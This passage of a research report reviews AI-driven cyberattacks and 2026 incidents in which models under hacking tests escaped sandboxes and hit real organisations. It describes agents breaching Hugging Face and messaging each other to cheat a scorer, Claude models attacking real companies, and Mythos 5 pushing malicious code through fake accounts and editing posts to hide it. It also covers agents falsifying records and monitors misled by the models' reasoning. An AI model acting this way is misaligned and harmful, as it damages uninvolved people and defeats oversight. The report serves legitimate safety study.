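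*Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) describes a campaign with a very different success rate. Attackers used agents against more than 1,200 websites and broke into just over 100 companies, or roughly 8% if each website belonged to a different company. Some of the successful intrusions cost about $50.

Equally capable attackers could produce both figures. Suppose that agents attack 100 companies and break into eight. If four of the eight victims disclose the attack, and only one of the other 92 companies does, the public record will show four successes in five attacks. Five Swiss cases can therefore show that AI agents do break into important organisations, but they are almost useless for estimating how often such attacks succeed.

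An 8% success rate is far below GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, AISI's well-secured test network. This is some evidence that range scores overestimate success in real attacks, although the attackers may have used a weaker model and probably spent much less effort on each target. The low rate is not very reassuring for society, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack companies that criminals would once have ignored, as Shao (2026) explains in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*.

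Undetected successes bias the record in the opposite direction, because a spy who copies a company's files and leaves no trace won't appear in any list of incidents. Because investigators mostly see the attacks that were easy to notice, they would conclude that AI attackers are easy to detect even if some had learned to avoid detection.

The largest public tally found for this comparison has the same limits. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. The number rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI did part of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). An increase this large probably reflects a real trend, but reporters and security companies also pay more attention to autonomous attacks than they used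 to. Only 57 of the 289 entries were reported by two or more independent publishers. The tally includes 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, although Google called its November case the first, so the definitions must differ.

Of the 289 entries in the tally, 170 don't name a model. This may be the tally's biggest gap for checking predictions, because nobody can compare those attacks with what testers said about the model before its release.

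Developers have better records. Anthropic can see which model an attacker used, what the attacker asked for, and often whether it worked. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and could in principle publish how many of those users attempted an intrusion and how many failed. Its September report describes only the most notable cases, and *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) points out that the report gives no overall figures for misuse. Even full figures would cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, and would leave out anyone running a downloaded model on their own computers, where no developer can see its use.

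## Test runs that reached the real internet

Some of the best-documented attacks on real systems in 2026 came from AI models taking hacking tests, not from criminals. The models went beyond the exercise and attacked people or companies unconnected to it.

To measure attack skill, testers tell a model to break into something, usually after switching off the filters that would stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to turn up. Testers therefore normally put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer that cannot reach outside systems. In 2026, models broke out of one company's sandboxes, found others that had been left open by mistake, and misused an internet connection that a government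 institute had left on deliberately.

### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size. Each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, had its own sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited flaws in this service to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

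METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

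Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved as intended. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

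OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was agents looking for solutions online, whereas METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Under both explanations, the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Some recognized that the company was outside their task and attacked it anyway. One of them hesitated for this reason, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

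OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not realise how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt, and the agents soon used it to communicate again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company connected the two events the next day.

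### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs. In August, the company discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and, according to its September assessment, found nothing else as serious.

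All seven runs used environments from one outside partner, Irregular, whose benchmarks have also supplied much of the evidence on the Astra models. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
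|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in one run, deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
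| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's systems after its own target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to stop eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going.

Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had found that its models reached the public internet during cyber tests, separately from the Hugging Face case. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that three companies were involved. The Next Web, which had earlier linked breaches at three developers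 to one vendor, sees a weakness in the supply chain for evaluations. This fits Anthropic's incidents, since one supplier's mistake affected four models, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked what they found.

### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

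In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used the accounts of several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

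A general security alarm, rather than anyone watching the test, exposed the activity. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible without going out of scope. But Mythos 5 also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions.

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the nine runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Much of what AISI counted also came from one agent's sustained effort.

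### What the incidents show about capability

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that AI agents can, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in a company's live systems, combine them, and spread through those systems. It happened four months before the criminal campaign that Google called the first fully automated attack.

Sol's failure on Zero Energy and its low score on Irregular's suite of real products gave no reason to expect this from a model of its size. But those results don't measure what hundreds of agents can do when they share discoveries for several days. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. An attacker who can afford many agents could try the same approach, so a score that is accurate for one agent can greatly understate what that attacker could do.

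Anthropic's incidents mostly show how little skill it takes to breach some real targets. The models used basic techniques such as guessing or exploiting weak passwords, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company, and about 25 actions later it was downloading users' email addresses. The test was harder than the real website, so the model's failure on it gave false reassurance about what it could do to a poorly protected company.

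The Mythos 5 attack had limited reach, but it succeeded against a real victim. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious software, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. The repository removed the software within an hour. One of the security companies still lost login details that gave access to a live database.

None of this was a field trial, in which researchers choose targets in advance and record every success and failure. Anthropic's list includes only cases in which a model got in, so it can't show how often models tried and failed. The six runs found in the original review are about one in 23,500, but that isn't a success rate, because most of the models had no reason to look beyond their task. The count also depends on the search, as Anthropic discovered when it found the missing transcripts.

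The targets were atypical companies that shared a name with a fictional business, happened to be next to a test machine on the network, or held something the agents thought would help them cheat. Some runs ended because of a time or token limit, so it is unclear how much further the models could have gone. Nobody can repeat the attacks to find out whether they succeeded by luck.

### Whether the models believed it was a simulation

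The incidents are more informative about propensity, because nobody had told the models to attack outsiders. But it is hard to tell what the models believed about their situation. If Mythos 5 sincerely thought the internet was fake, its actions show bad judgement about its surroundings, but if it suspected the internet was real and carried on, they show it was willing to risk harming people.

In July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had written that the systems they found were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

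To test the July account, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the original model had received, in isolation. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise signs of the real internet, but something about the run made it explain them away.

Its answers also changed as the run progressed. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the malicious software, the model acknowledged the possibility up to about 88% of the time. When it published the software, it almost never did, although it had seen more evidence by then. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told its answer was a private note its operators wouldn't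 read (27% versus 13%).

In the most informative experiments, the researchers cut the transcript shortly before the model committed to its plan, added clues that the internet was real, and had the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. This suggests that a mistaken belief about whether the target was real was not the main cause.

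The model's belief about whether the internet was real did affect its behavior to some extent. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of publishing the software, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model abandoned its original method when told that the internet was real, but not when it only had strong evidence. Anyone about to publish malicious software should stop unless they are nearly certain that the internet is fake.

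A reminder not to touch other systems had a similarly limited effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions created momentum that a single instruction could not overcome for long.

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, the tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations. The experiments with edited transcripts are more persuasive because they compare the model's behaviour under different conditions. Their weakness is that each continuation starts from a transcript that already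 contains many of the model's questionable decisions.

Opus 4.7's main failure was treating anything the test network could reach as a permitted target. Mistaking the company for a simulation does not explain this. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it described the company as real 89% of the time and its actions as permitted 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always answered that its actions weren't permitted. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of continuations in which it interacted with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

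The internal research model recognised a real company and stopped by itself, which made it look like the encouraging case in July. Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

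*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated versions of the test to study the AI Security Institute's own incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This supports Anthropic's revised view, and the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

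### Reproducing the incidents in simulation

Anthropic then built simulated scenarios to see how a wider range of models would behave from the start. An AI auditor simulated the environment, including the websites and people the model encountered. In one scenario, the model had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going out of scope. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary programming work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

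| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models here, did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking scenario, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. The two newer models took severe actions at least as often as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and versions of both older models had attacked real organisations. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic's chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

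Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits to test willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model had as many, its true attack rate could still be up to about 6%. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so even a much lower rate could have produced some attacks. The test also used Anthropic's models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models would repeat the attack.

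Mythos 5's results were 82% in one scenario and 0% in another. How likely a model is to attack outsiders therefore depends heavily on the details of the scenario, and no single percentage describes it.

A simulation may make a model seem more harmful than it would be on a real network. In every run that Anthropic flagged as severely harmful, the model correctly thought at least part of the situation was fake. The messages from simulated people, for example, may have read like AI writing. A model that attacks an obviously fake company might leave a real one alone, but recognising a safety test could also make it behave better than usual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated.

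Even so, discarding every run in which a model wrote that it was in a simulation would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. A model that is willing to do harm whenever it judges its environment to be simulated is safe only if it can reliably recognize a real one, and these models could not.

The design of the hacking scenario probably also inflates the rates, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and the task has no permitted solution. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use, so the 33% figure isn't an estimate of how likely Mythos 5.1 is to attack someone while doing a normal job. The comparison between 82% and 33% is more reliable than either figure alone, since both models faced an auditor with the same aims.

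Anthropic has some evidence that training matters. While developing Mythos 5, it left out a set of training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8. These scores also come from simulated tests, so they don't fully settle the disagreement about awareness.

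OpenAI built a test of whether models stay within their permitted targets during ExploitGym. It found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that behaviour in a stripped-down test is a poor guide to behaviour in the product. But OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. A 100-fold reduction would leave a rate of 0.5% if the original was 50%, but 0.005% if it was 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra's conduct in the AI Security Institute's simulation also showed that newer OpenAI models aren't necessarily more restrained.

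### How testers changed their methods

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Its internal tests now have a monitor that can block an attempt to break out before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

- cut off internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation
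- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test
- confirm that the task has a solution
- state which targets and actions are permitted
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope

Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. When such a claim turns out to be false, as it did in all seven of Anthropic's runs, the model has a reason to doubt that what it sees is real. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails, though the experiments with reminders suggest that a model may not follow it for long.

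Monitoring has weaknesses too. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged about 50%. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so these cases are an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

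OpenAI now separates risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

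AISI used to allow internet access by default on its cyber ranges and now requires a reason for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard at AISI. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Restricting internet access makes the tests safer but less realistic, since a human attacker can go online for information and tools. The Astra models could not do this on Zero Energy.

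METR's published findings cover only the Hugging Face case. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact confidential information, though METR says no redaction affected its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks from September, but appears not to have published any findings on them by early December.
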